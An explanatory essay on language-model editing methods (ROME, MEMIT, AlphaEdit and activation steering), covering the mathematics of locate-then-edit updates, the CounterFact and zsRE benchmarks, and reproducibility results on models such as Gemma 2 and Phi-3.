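# Whether Model-Editing Techniques Work Across Models, and What Theory Should Support Them

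## What is a model edit, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

A model edit changes one thing about how a trained neural network behaves by altering a few of its internal numbers, without further training. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up errors from their training text, and what they have learned goes out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a single fact is far too expensive, so editing is an attractive alternative. Researchers can also use editing to test their understanding of a network, because if they know how it recalls a fact, they should be able to change that fact. But they developed most editing techniques on a handful of models, many of them small and now old, and it is far from clear how well the results apply to other models.

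### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains in detail. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and the model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. To write a sentence, it picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

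Each layer has two main parts. The first is attention, which consists of several attention heads working side by side. A head gathers information from earlier tokens and brings it to the current one. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector at "it" is of little use until some head has brought over information from "chicken". The second part is the feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), which treats each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, the up-projection, to get a longer vector (2,048 numbers from 512 in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the original length:

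$$\text{MLP}(z) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,z)$$

Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it, so that the vector $h$ at a given token after layer $\ell$ is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is what attention contributed and $m$ what the MLP contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Whatever an early layer writes into it stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it. Transformers also rescale their vectors at certain points, a step called layer normalisation, and designs differ over where they do so. That looks like a detail, but it can decide whether an edit works.

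The last distinction is between weights and activations. Weights are the entries of all these matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The six billion parameters of GPT-J, a model from 2021, are its weights. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the vectors that the model computes from its weights and a particular text, so they change with each prompt.

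### Concepts as directions

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and much of the work on editing assumes that a concept can correspond to a direction in that space. The classic example comes from the word vectors of 2013. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen". This difference seems to be a male-to-female direction, and adding it to "king" lands near "queen". Researchers can measure how far an activation lies along such a direction to detect whether the concept is present (this is probing), or they can push the activation along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

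Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found support for the hypothesis in many models and for many concepts, including sentiment and grammatical gender. The strong version, that every concept a network uses is a direction, looks false because transformers represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is safe but does not specify which concepts or in which models. The results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. One of the survey's examples is a small transformer that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that looked for "black" against "white" on each square were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes that looked for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. The survey also warns that evidence from one model does not guarantee the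 same result in another with different training data or a different architecture.

Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs. The individual coordinates of a direction therefore have no meaning outside the model it came from.

### Weight edits and steering

Model edits come in two kinds, according to whether they act on weights or on activations.

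A weight edit permanently changes some of a model's weights. In the best-known case, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) altered a single MLP matrix in GPT-J so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), makes a "rank-one" change, which affects an input only to the extent that the input points along one chosen direction, here the one associated with the Eiffel Tower. When asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model recommended a train to Rome. It also answered "the Vatican" when asked what stood across from the tower.

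Steering leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector to the residual stream:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

with $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. In 2024 the public could try a version of this for a day. As Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* recounts, the company's researchers had found a combination of neurons in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at any mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. They turned it up, and the bridge began to appear in most answers. A user who asked how to spend $10 got the advice to drive across it and pay the toll. Nobody had told the model to talk about bridges or given it extra training on them. A more common way to obtain a steering vector is to average the activations over examples that have some property, do the same for examples that lack it, and subtract. Anthropic's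 *Persona vectors* describes this kind of procedure for traits such as sycophancy.

A weight edit is saved in the model file, so everyone who runs that file gets it. Steering lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the vector, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model. Weight edits usually target one narrow fact, whereas a steering vector tends to affect everything the model writes.

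### Four things "generalise" can mean

Researchers use "generalise" in at least four senses, so two of them can both report that an edit generalises and mean unrelated things. In papers on weight editing, the "generalization" column almost always shows whether the model still gives the edited fact when the prompt is reworded. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses "generalisability" to mean whether a finding about one model holds for another.

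Meng and colleagues edited a model using one sentence, which said that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and then tested it on others, such as "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to". They scored efficacy, which is whether the edit works on its own prompt; paraphrase generalisation, which is whether it works on rewordings; and specificity, which is whether it leaves neighbouring facts alone, so that the Louvre stays in Paris. The bar for the first two is fairly low, because the model only has to rate "Rome" as more probable than "Paris", which need not make "Rome" its first choice. The published version of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reported 99.9% efficacy and 99.1% on paraphrases over 2,000 test facts in GPT-J, with specificity at 78.9%, compared with 83.0% before editing. The three scores are only informative together, since ordinary fine-tuning on the new sentence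 also scored 100% and 96.6% on the first two, but its specificity fell to 10.3% because the model now gave the new answer for the neighbours too.

So the Rome edit passes this test comfortably, but it fails another that most people would expect it to pass too. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests prompts that leave out the words "Eiffel Tower". A prompt that starts from Rome gets text about the Colosseum, as if nobody had edited the model, and one that starts from Paris still gets text that places the tower there. The post uses a small number of prompts, mostly on the smaller GPT-2, but Meng and colleagues state the same limit. Editing "the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle" does not change "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits. A person who learned that the tower had moved would update both directions at once.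 In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separate this kind of test from paraphrasing and call it portability, meaning whether the edit carries over to aliases, causal consequences and reversed relations. They note that many editing studies never measure it.

Facts continually go out of date, so a practical editor would have to make thousands of changes to the same model. According to the LessWrong post, ROME managed about ten before the model's performance degraded. Later methods last far longer. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) retested AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that previously stored facts do not use. Efficacy on the four models tested was between 97% and 99.8% after 2,000 successive edits, but between 48% and 49% after 5,000. That is about chance, because efficacy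 only measures which of two answers is more probable. The original evaluation had stopped at 3,000 edits. On GPT-J, efficacy was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real or a measurement error. Ren and colleagues found that methods which rewrite weights consistently damaged the model's core abilities, and that looking up the new facts in an external text store did better in every condition they tried.

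**Transfer of the method** means rerunning the same editing procedure from scratch on another model. Editing a second model this way to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome produces a different change to different weights. Suresh and Hariharan's results show that this kind of transfer can be very uneven. With 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, but only 45% on Google's Gemma2-2B and 49% on Microsoft's Phi3-3.8B, which had scored 46% before any editing.

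**An edit itself might transfer to other models.** A vector that steers one model might also steer another, which would save the work of finding it again. But it can't be used unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the hidden states of two models lie in spaces with different dimensions and bases, which is the rotation problem with a change of size added. They run both models on the same neutral text, fit a linear map $M$ that predicts the second model's activations from the first's, and replace the steering vector $v$ with $Mv$. This partly works. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that vectors that make a model answer in a given language, when moved from a smaller Gemma 2 model to a larger one, worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between.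 Weight edits are harder to transfer because a rank-one change has the shape of the matrix it was computed for and is defined in terms of that matrix's inputs.

Success in one of these senses is weak evidence for success in the others. The 99.8% on Qwen measures performance on the edited sentences, so Qwen might still name the wrong tower when asked about Paris. If a vector from one model fails in another, a researcher may still find an excellent counterpart there by running the recipe again on the second model.

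### The two questions

The third and fourth senses raise the first question in this subject, which is whether success on a few models tells us anything about the rest. Trott frames it as a problem of samples and populations. Psychologists who study a few hundred people want to draw conclusions about people in general, and they have learned to worry when nearly all their subjects are English speakers from rich countries. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, also want to generalise, but they have a poorer idea of what they are sampling from. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, all of which can affect what happens inside it, and he finds no clear principles for what a representative sample of language models would be. In practice, researchers study the models that are convenient. Editing requires access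 to a model's internals, so outside researchers work on models with downloadable weights, mostly small ones. Suresh and Hariharan, for example, edited models with one to eight billion parameters.

The second question is whether an explanation of why an edit works improves that inference. There is a good argument that it should. Successes on three models alone don't show which features of those models mattered. An explanation names conditions that a researcher can check in a fourth model before editing it, for instance that the MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the last token of its name.

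The explanation, though, is itself a finding about particular models. If researchers identify a mechanism in GPT-2, Trott asks, which other models are likely to have it, and on what grounds could anyone say so? One could also skip the explanation and test the edit directly on the new model, which takes little effort if the model is small and open. To be useful, an explanation would then have to predict what direct testing does not cover, such as consequences missing from the benchmark (as with the tower that was still in Paris), the effects of the five-thousandth edit, or how the edit would work on models that do not exist yet.

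## How does locating a fact and rewriting it work?

Meng and colleagues ran an experiment called causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the last token of a subject's name. They used this result to choose which weights ROME should change. Later locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, also use tracing to choose where to edit and then linear algebra to compute the new weights.

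### Causal tracing

GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find out which of its internal vectors carry the answer, Meng and colleagues ran the model on each prompt in three ways.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers record the residual stream at every token and layer, along with the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, so the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
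3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of a vector is the amount of probability that restoring it wins back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}[\text{Seattle}] - P_{\text{corrupted}}[\text{Seattle}]$$

A large indirect effect means that this one vector holds much of the information needed to produce the correct answer, since the subject is still garbled elsewhere. Meng and colleagues repeated the restored run for every token and layer and averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly.

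The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. The effect at the subject was the new finding. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at "Needle" cannot depend on the words after it, so the model must be collecting information about the Space Needle before it processes the words that specify which fact is needed.

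Meng and colleagues next tested which part of the layers does this. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They also restored a vector while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but vectors from higher layers did not. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs did not have this result. The low-layer vectors therefore help only because the middle MLPs process them, and by the higher layers the MLPs have already added their contribution.

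From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes a subject and outputs properties of that subject. In their account, these outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in the late layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact, partly because other researchers had found that reordering a transformer's layers changes its behaviour little.

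The evidence for the general pattern is good, but the pattern is an average, and some facts don't follow it. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player", and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" it is "Mitsubishi". Tracing measures activations rather than weights, so it doesn't by itself show that the weights at the site it identifies are the best ones to change.

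### ROME: one fact, one matrix

To turn the site into an edit, Meng and colleagues treated the MLP's down-projection matrix, $W$ from here on, as a memory. The long vector that this matrix multiplies is the key, $k$, and the MLP's output is the value:

$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,z), \qquad Wk = \text{value}$$

On this view, the key identifies the Eiffel Tower and the value holds the information the model stores about it. Changing the fact means changing $W$ so that the same key gives a new value $v$.

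Meng and colleagues compute the key $k$ by running the model on short random openings followed by the subject's name, then averaging the keys recorded at the name's last token. Without the openings, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Since the key comes from the subject's last token, it is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's location, height or designer. The new value therefore has to encode both the new location and everything else the model would have recalled at that point.

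**The value.** No formula gives the vector that means "is in Rome", so ROME searches for it. The weights stay fixed, and a free vector $x$ takes the place of the MLP's output at the last subject token. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the vector in whatever direction lowers a loss, adjusts $x$ for at most 20 steps. The loss has two parts:

$$-\log P_x[\text{Rome} \mid \text{"The Eiffel Tower is in"}] \; + \; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_x[\,\cdot \mid \text{"The Eiffel Tower is a"}] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid \text{"The Eiffel Tower is a"}]\big)$$

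The first part rewards a high probability for "Rome". The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises any change in how the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is a", which helps preserve the fact that it is a tower. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty does not always work. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to output that Microsoft had developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift.

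**The update.** It remains to change $W$ so that key $k$ gives $v$. The simplest way is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The vector $v - Wk$ is the difference between the value we want and the current one. Multiplying the row vector $k^{\top}/(k^{\top}k)$ by an input measures how far the input points along $k$. The product is 1 for $k$ itself, so its output becomes exactly $v$, and 0 for any key at right angles to $k$, so that key's output stays the same. Keys in between get part of the change.

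Take a memory with only two dimensions, where $W$ is the identity matrix and so returns every key unchanged. Let $k = (1,0)$ and let the new value be $v = (0,1)$. Then $v - Wk = (-1,1)$, and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit works, since $(1,0)$ now gives $(0,1)$. But suppose another fact has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. It overlaps with $k$ by 0.6, so it gets 0.6 of the change, and its value moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. In the same way, editing the Eiffel Tower's location could also change where the model places the Louvre.

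The published version of ROME reduces this damage with a covariance term. Collect many old keys as the columns of a matrix $K$, and let $V = WK$ be their current values. ROME looks for the matrix that keeps the total squared error on these pairs as small as possible, on condition that $\hat W k = v$ exactly. Solving this by the standard method (Lagrange multipliers) gives a change that satisfies $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{\top}$, where $C = KK^{\top}$ and $\Lambda$ is a vector that the condition determines. Hence

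$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

The only difference from the simple form is that $C^{-1}k$ replaces $k$. The matrix $C$ is large in directions that many keys share, so its inverse shrinks those directions, and the edit responds mostly to what is unusual about the Eiffel Tower's key. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys the model produced on Wikipedia text. In the small example, suppose the sample contains $(1,0)$ once, $(0,1)$ once and $(0.6,0.8)$ nine times. The value for $(0.6,0.8)$ then moves only to about $(0.51, 0.89)$ instead of $(0, 1.4)$.

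### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME insists that the new fact fit exactly, which suits a single edit. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, wanted to insert thousands of facts at once, so they gave up the exact condition. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the new values in $V_1$, and minimises the squared error on the old and new pairs together:

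$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

Since $W$ already fits the old pairs, most of the terms cancel, and the solution is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is again the covariance of old keys from Wikipedia, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets the weight of the old facts relative to the new ones. In tests on GPT-J, raising $\lambda$ protected other facts and kept the text fluent, but fewer edits succeeded. The best compromise was a $\lambda$ of around 10,000.

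*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) says that ROME and MEMIT share one objective, to preserve the old pairs and memorise the new ones. ROME requires the new pairs to be memorised exactly, while MEMIT only keeps the error small. The strict requirement seems to help when there are few edits, since ROME's edits then held up better under rewording. The original formulas for both methods include the covariance of old keys, which protects old facts, but only on average. Suresh and Hariharan leave this term out and say that neither method has an explicit way to protect existing knowledge, which is true only of their simplified formulas.

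MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. It first searches for the vector $\delta$ that would produce the new fact if added to the residual stream after layer 8, at the last subject token. It then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies one sixth of $\delta$. Because that edit alters what layer 4 receives, MEMIT recomputes the keys before layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is still missing. Layer 5 supplies a quarter of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Spreading the change gave better scores than editing fewer layers.

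### AlphaEdit: staying out of the way of old facts

Small errors build up when a model is edited repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) inserted 2,000 facts into GPT-J one after another. GPT-J forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, but with both methods its answers about neighbouring subjects steadily got worse.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to MEMIT's objective, which trades off preserving old facts against adding new ones. It drops the term for the old facts and allows only changes that cannot affect them. Each row of $\Delta$ must be at right angles to every preserved key, so that $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Then $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, and every preserved key gives exactly the value it gave before. The set of directions that meet this condition is called a null space.

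To find them, AlphaEdit takes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, computes $K_0K_0^{\top}$, and breaks it into eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue that shows how much the preserved keys use that direction. AlphaEdit keeps the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 and builds from them a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from a vector. For a batch of new facts, with $K_p$ holding the keys of earlier edits, the update is

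$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large updates, which keeps the solution stable. AlphaEdit computes $P$ once and reuses it for every later edit, so it needs little more computation than MEMIT.

AlphaEdit's protection of the old keys is approximate, because its cutoff of 0.01 admits directions that those keys use slightly. A strict null space would be empty or close to it, since 100,000 keys in a space with far fewer dimensions will normally use every direction at least a little.

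The small example shows the other catch. To protect the key $(0.6,0.8)$ completely, the update can respond only to the direction at right angles to it, $(0.8,-0.6)$. If we leave out the size penalty and require the edit to fit exactly, the result is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

$(1,0)$ still gives $(0,1)$, as we wanted, and $(0.6,0.8)$ keeps its old value. But a third key, $(0,1)$, which the simple update left unchanged, now gives $(0.75, 0.25)$. We didn't require its value to stay the same, and in two dimensions the requirements on the other two keys fully determine the update.

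A real MLP has thousands of dimensions and therefore far more free directions, but their number is still finite. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that AlphaEdit collapsed by 5,000 edits because the free directions had filled up, though GPT-J's later recovery is hard to explain that way.

### CounterFact and zsRE

Most results in this field come from two sets of test questions. Meng and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, for ROME. Each of its 21,919 records requires the editor to insert a false fact. In one record, the editor must change the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record contains the editing prompt, two rewordings of it, ten prompts about other organisations in Ankara, and prompts for open-ended text about the university. The ten prompts about other organisations are a demanding test because those organisations' keys probably resemble the university's.

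The older dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers, such as the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service. Each record also includes a rewording of the question and one question on an unrelated subject.

| Measure | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The new answer is more probable than the old one on the editing prompt | The new answer is the model's first choice |
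| Paraphrase generalisation | The same test on rewordings | The same test on a rewording |
| Specificity | The true answer is still more probable than the new one for similar subjects | The model's first choice is correct on an unrelated question |
| Fluency | Variety of two- and three-word sequences in generated text, which falls when the model repeats itself | Not measured |
| Consistency | Similarity of wording between generated text and Wikipedia articles on things that really have the new property | Not measured |

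Papers often combine the first three measures into one score, their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

The specificity test in zsRE is weak because a random question is unlikely to be related to the edited fact. When Meng and colleagues tested seven editors on GPT-2 XL, specificity on zsRE stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning looked harmless on zsRE, but on CounterFact it cut specificity from 78.1% to 40.4%.

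The MEMIT experiments used all five CounterFact measures. These are the scores after 10,000 edits to GPT-J:

| | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 | 15.9 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 | 40.1 |

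Fine-tuning has the highest efficacy in the table, but its fluency score shows that the model can no longer write properly. ROME scores about 50% on three measures, as would a model choosing between two answers at random. Its text is varied enough to pass for fluent, but its consistency score of 3.3 shows that the text has little to do with the subject. MEMIT performs well, though its specificity is still about ten points below the unedited model's.

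AlphaEdit's main advantage over MEMIT is on a newer model, Llama 3. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter version, in batches of 100, and efficacy was 98.9% with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On GPT-J the two were about level, at 99.8% and 98.6%. Even with AlphaEdit, specificity on Llama 3 dropped from 89.5% to 67.9%. The neighbouring facts in CounterFact evidently have keys that the protected sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts does not cover well, so the guarantee for that sample does not extend to all the facts stored in the model.

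CounterFact is also limited by its short answers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that 20,534 of the 20,877 CounterFact records they examined have a one-token answer with Llama 3's tokenizer. A high score on CounterFact is therefore very little evidence that a method can insert a longer name or a phrase.

### What the methods assume about a model

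The formulas for treating $W$ as a linear memory hold for any matrix in any network, because we can define the old values as whatever $W$ currently outputs, which $W$ fits perfectly. The method also assumes that the network looks up facts as key-value pairs in these MLPs, that different subjects have sufficiently different keys, and that keeping the values for a sample of keys also keeps the rest of the model's knowledge. These assumptions suit facts with a subject, a relation and an object. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer", the paper that introduced MEMIT, says that the method does not cover spatial reasoning, mathematics or knowledge of how to do things. Treating the MLPs as a key-value memory also explains why the Eiffel Tower edit does not affect prompts that start from Rome. Those prompts never mention the tower, so they never produce its key.

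The editor has to read the key at the token where the model looks up the subject. In practice, the code uses the last token of the subject's name, and which token that is depends on how the model splits text. Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit's guarantee also depends on this step. If the code reads the wrong token, the update will still be orthogonal to a set of keys, but not to the keys that needed protecting.

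All three methods assume that whatever they add to the MLP's output reaches the residual stream at the same size. MEMIT depends on this most, because the shares from its six layers have to add up to $\delta$. Some newer models, including Google's Gemma 2, normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The size of the change that reaches the stream then depends on the rest of the output, and Suresh and Hariharan think this may be why AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2.

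In a model that reads from left to right, words after the subject can't change its key, so the edit uses the same key whatever the question. The search for the new value also relies on this order, because it scores each token of the new answer given the tokens before it, just as the model will generate them. Masked diffusion models instead start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. Park and Jo found that edits to these models worked for one-token answers but failed more often as the answers got longer.

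## Do weight edits work on other architectures?

Several groups have rerun the locate-then-edit methods from scratch on networks other than GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, with results ranging from near-perfect scores to badly damaged models. The cause of a failed edit is often hard to identify, partly because the scoring code was also written for the older models and can break on a new one.

### AlphaEdit on eight models

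Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit's published code, changing only its software dependencies, and made 2,000 edits to each model in batches of 100, once with CounterFact and once with zsRE. On the three models from the original evaluation (Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J), CounterFact efficacy was between 99.3% and 99.8%. The three models' efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores on CounterFact were all within 1.1 points of those Fang and colleagues published, and the largest gap on zsRE was about two points.

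The measures of generated text did not reproduce. Fang and colleagues reported a consistency score of 42.1 for the edited GPT-J and 32.4 for Llama 3 8B, but Suresh and Hariharan measured 15.4 and 3.4. They found a likely fault in the function that generates text, which can misalign longer prompts when it batches them with shorter ones. Generating from one prompt at a time brought the unedited models closer to the published values, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. Either another fault remains, or AlphaEdit harms a model's writing in a way that the other three scores don't detect because they cover only short answers.

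There were no published settings for the five new models, so Suresh and Hariharan chose the layers by rule of thumb, editing MLPs about 15 to 30% of the way through each network. Each cell below gives the percentage scores before and after 2,000 edits.

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.3 → 91.7 | 17.0 → 87.0 | 85.1 → 60.0 | 29.9 → 88.0 |
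| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 → 97.5 | 13.6 → 90.9 | 87.1 → 66.5 | 32.7 → 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 → 99.8 | 18.8 → 88.8 | 84.0 → 80.0 | 40.9 → 96.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.8 → 45.3 | 16.6 → 48.2 | 86.1 → 55.2 | 10.9 → 0.4 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.4 → 48.9 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 54.5 → 49.7 | 2.2 → 0.0 |

The Llama 3.2 models are smaller versions of Llama 3, and Qwen2.5 has nearly the same layer design, so these successes are stronger evidence that AlphaEdit works across model sizes and training data than across architectures. Gemma 2 and Phi-3 differ more from the Llama design, and both ended up near 50% on CounterFact and near zero on zsRE. But they started from very different scores, which suggests that editing failed for different reasons.

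### Gemma 2

The first run on Gemma 2 gave scores near zero, partly because of a bug. Gemma's tokenizer puts a beginning-of-text marker in front of every string, so the code looked up the probability of that marker instead of the answer. After the fix, the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20 as the continuation of "The capital of France is", compared with 0.0001 for "Berlin". The test now works on Gemma 2, but the edits still fail.

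The edits also do harm, reducing specificity from 86.1% to 55.2%. On zsRE, Gemma 2 lost nearly all its previously correct answers, including those to unrelated questions, where accuracy dropped from 12.4% to 0.5%.

The step that Suresh and Hariharan blame, and that Llama lacks, is the extra normalisation of the MLP's output:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{RMSNorm}(Wk), \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{g \odot x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

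Here $d$ is the length of the vector, and $g$ holds learned scaling factors, one for each coordinate. Suppose the MLP outputs $(3,4)$ and an edit adds another $(3,4)$ to it. The formula divides $(3,4)$ by 3.54 and $(6,8)$ by 7.07, which gives identical results, so the edit has no effect. An edit that points in another direction does change the result, but the change differs in size from the one AlphaEdit calculated.

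This could explain why the new facts don't take hold, but it explains the loss of old facts less well. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that normalisation also weakens AlphaEdit's guarantee, but for a protected key $k_0$ the update satisfies $\Delta k_0 = 0$. The edit therefore doesn't change the MLP's output for that key before normalisation, so it can't change it afterwards. Any damage would have to be indirect, for example if a mismatch in scale led to oversized updates that affected keys the protected sample covers poorly.

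Results on OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also count against normalisation as the full explanation. OLMo 2 normalises its MLP outputs at the same point. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact facts into the 7-billion-parameter version in one batch, with 96.1% efficacy. The new answer was more probable than the old one on 83.1% of paraphrases, but the paraphrase score was only 44.3% on a stricter test, which counts how many of the answer's tokens are the model's first choice. AlphaEdit searches for new values in the same way as MEMIT, so normalisation after the MLP can't be enough on its own to make these edits fail.

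Gemma 2 also differs from OLMo 2 in normalising the MLP's input as well as its output, and Suresh and Hariharan did not trace where Gemma 2 recalls facts. They also say the model may be more fragile, given its low zsRE scores before editing. Running their code on OLMo 2, or editing Gemma 2 at layers chosen by tracing, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Phi-3

Before any edit, Phi-3 gave CounterFact's false answer a higher probability than the true one 46% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 11 to 16% for the other new models. After "The capital of France is", it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017. Yet when Suresh and Hariharan let it write freely, its text was fluent and factually sensible, so the test evidently fails to measure much of the model's factual knowledge. Its score of 49% after editing is therefore no evidence about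 whether the edits worked, and the rise of 2.5 points is too small to distinguish from noise.

Suresh and Hariharan's tentative explanation is that Phi-3 uses fused matrices. Most Llama-style models have separate matrices for the attention queries, keys and values, and separate ones for the two parallel projections at the start of the MLP. Phi-3 stores each group as one large matrix. They suggest that this changes the geometry of the activations, so that tracing points to the wrong layer or token.

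Phi-3's stacked matrices seem unlikely to explain AlphaEdit's trouble with the model. Multiplying by one stacked matrix and splitting the result gives the same numbers as multiplying by the separate matrices. GPT-2 XL also stores its queries, keys and values in one matrix, and AlphaEdit works well there. The attention keys are also different vectors from the MLP keys that AlphaEdit edits. AlphaEdit changes the down-projection, which is a separate matrix in Phi-3, as in the other models.

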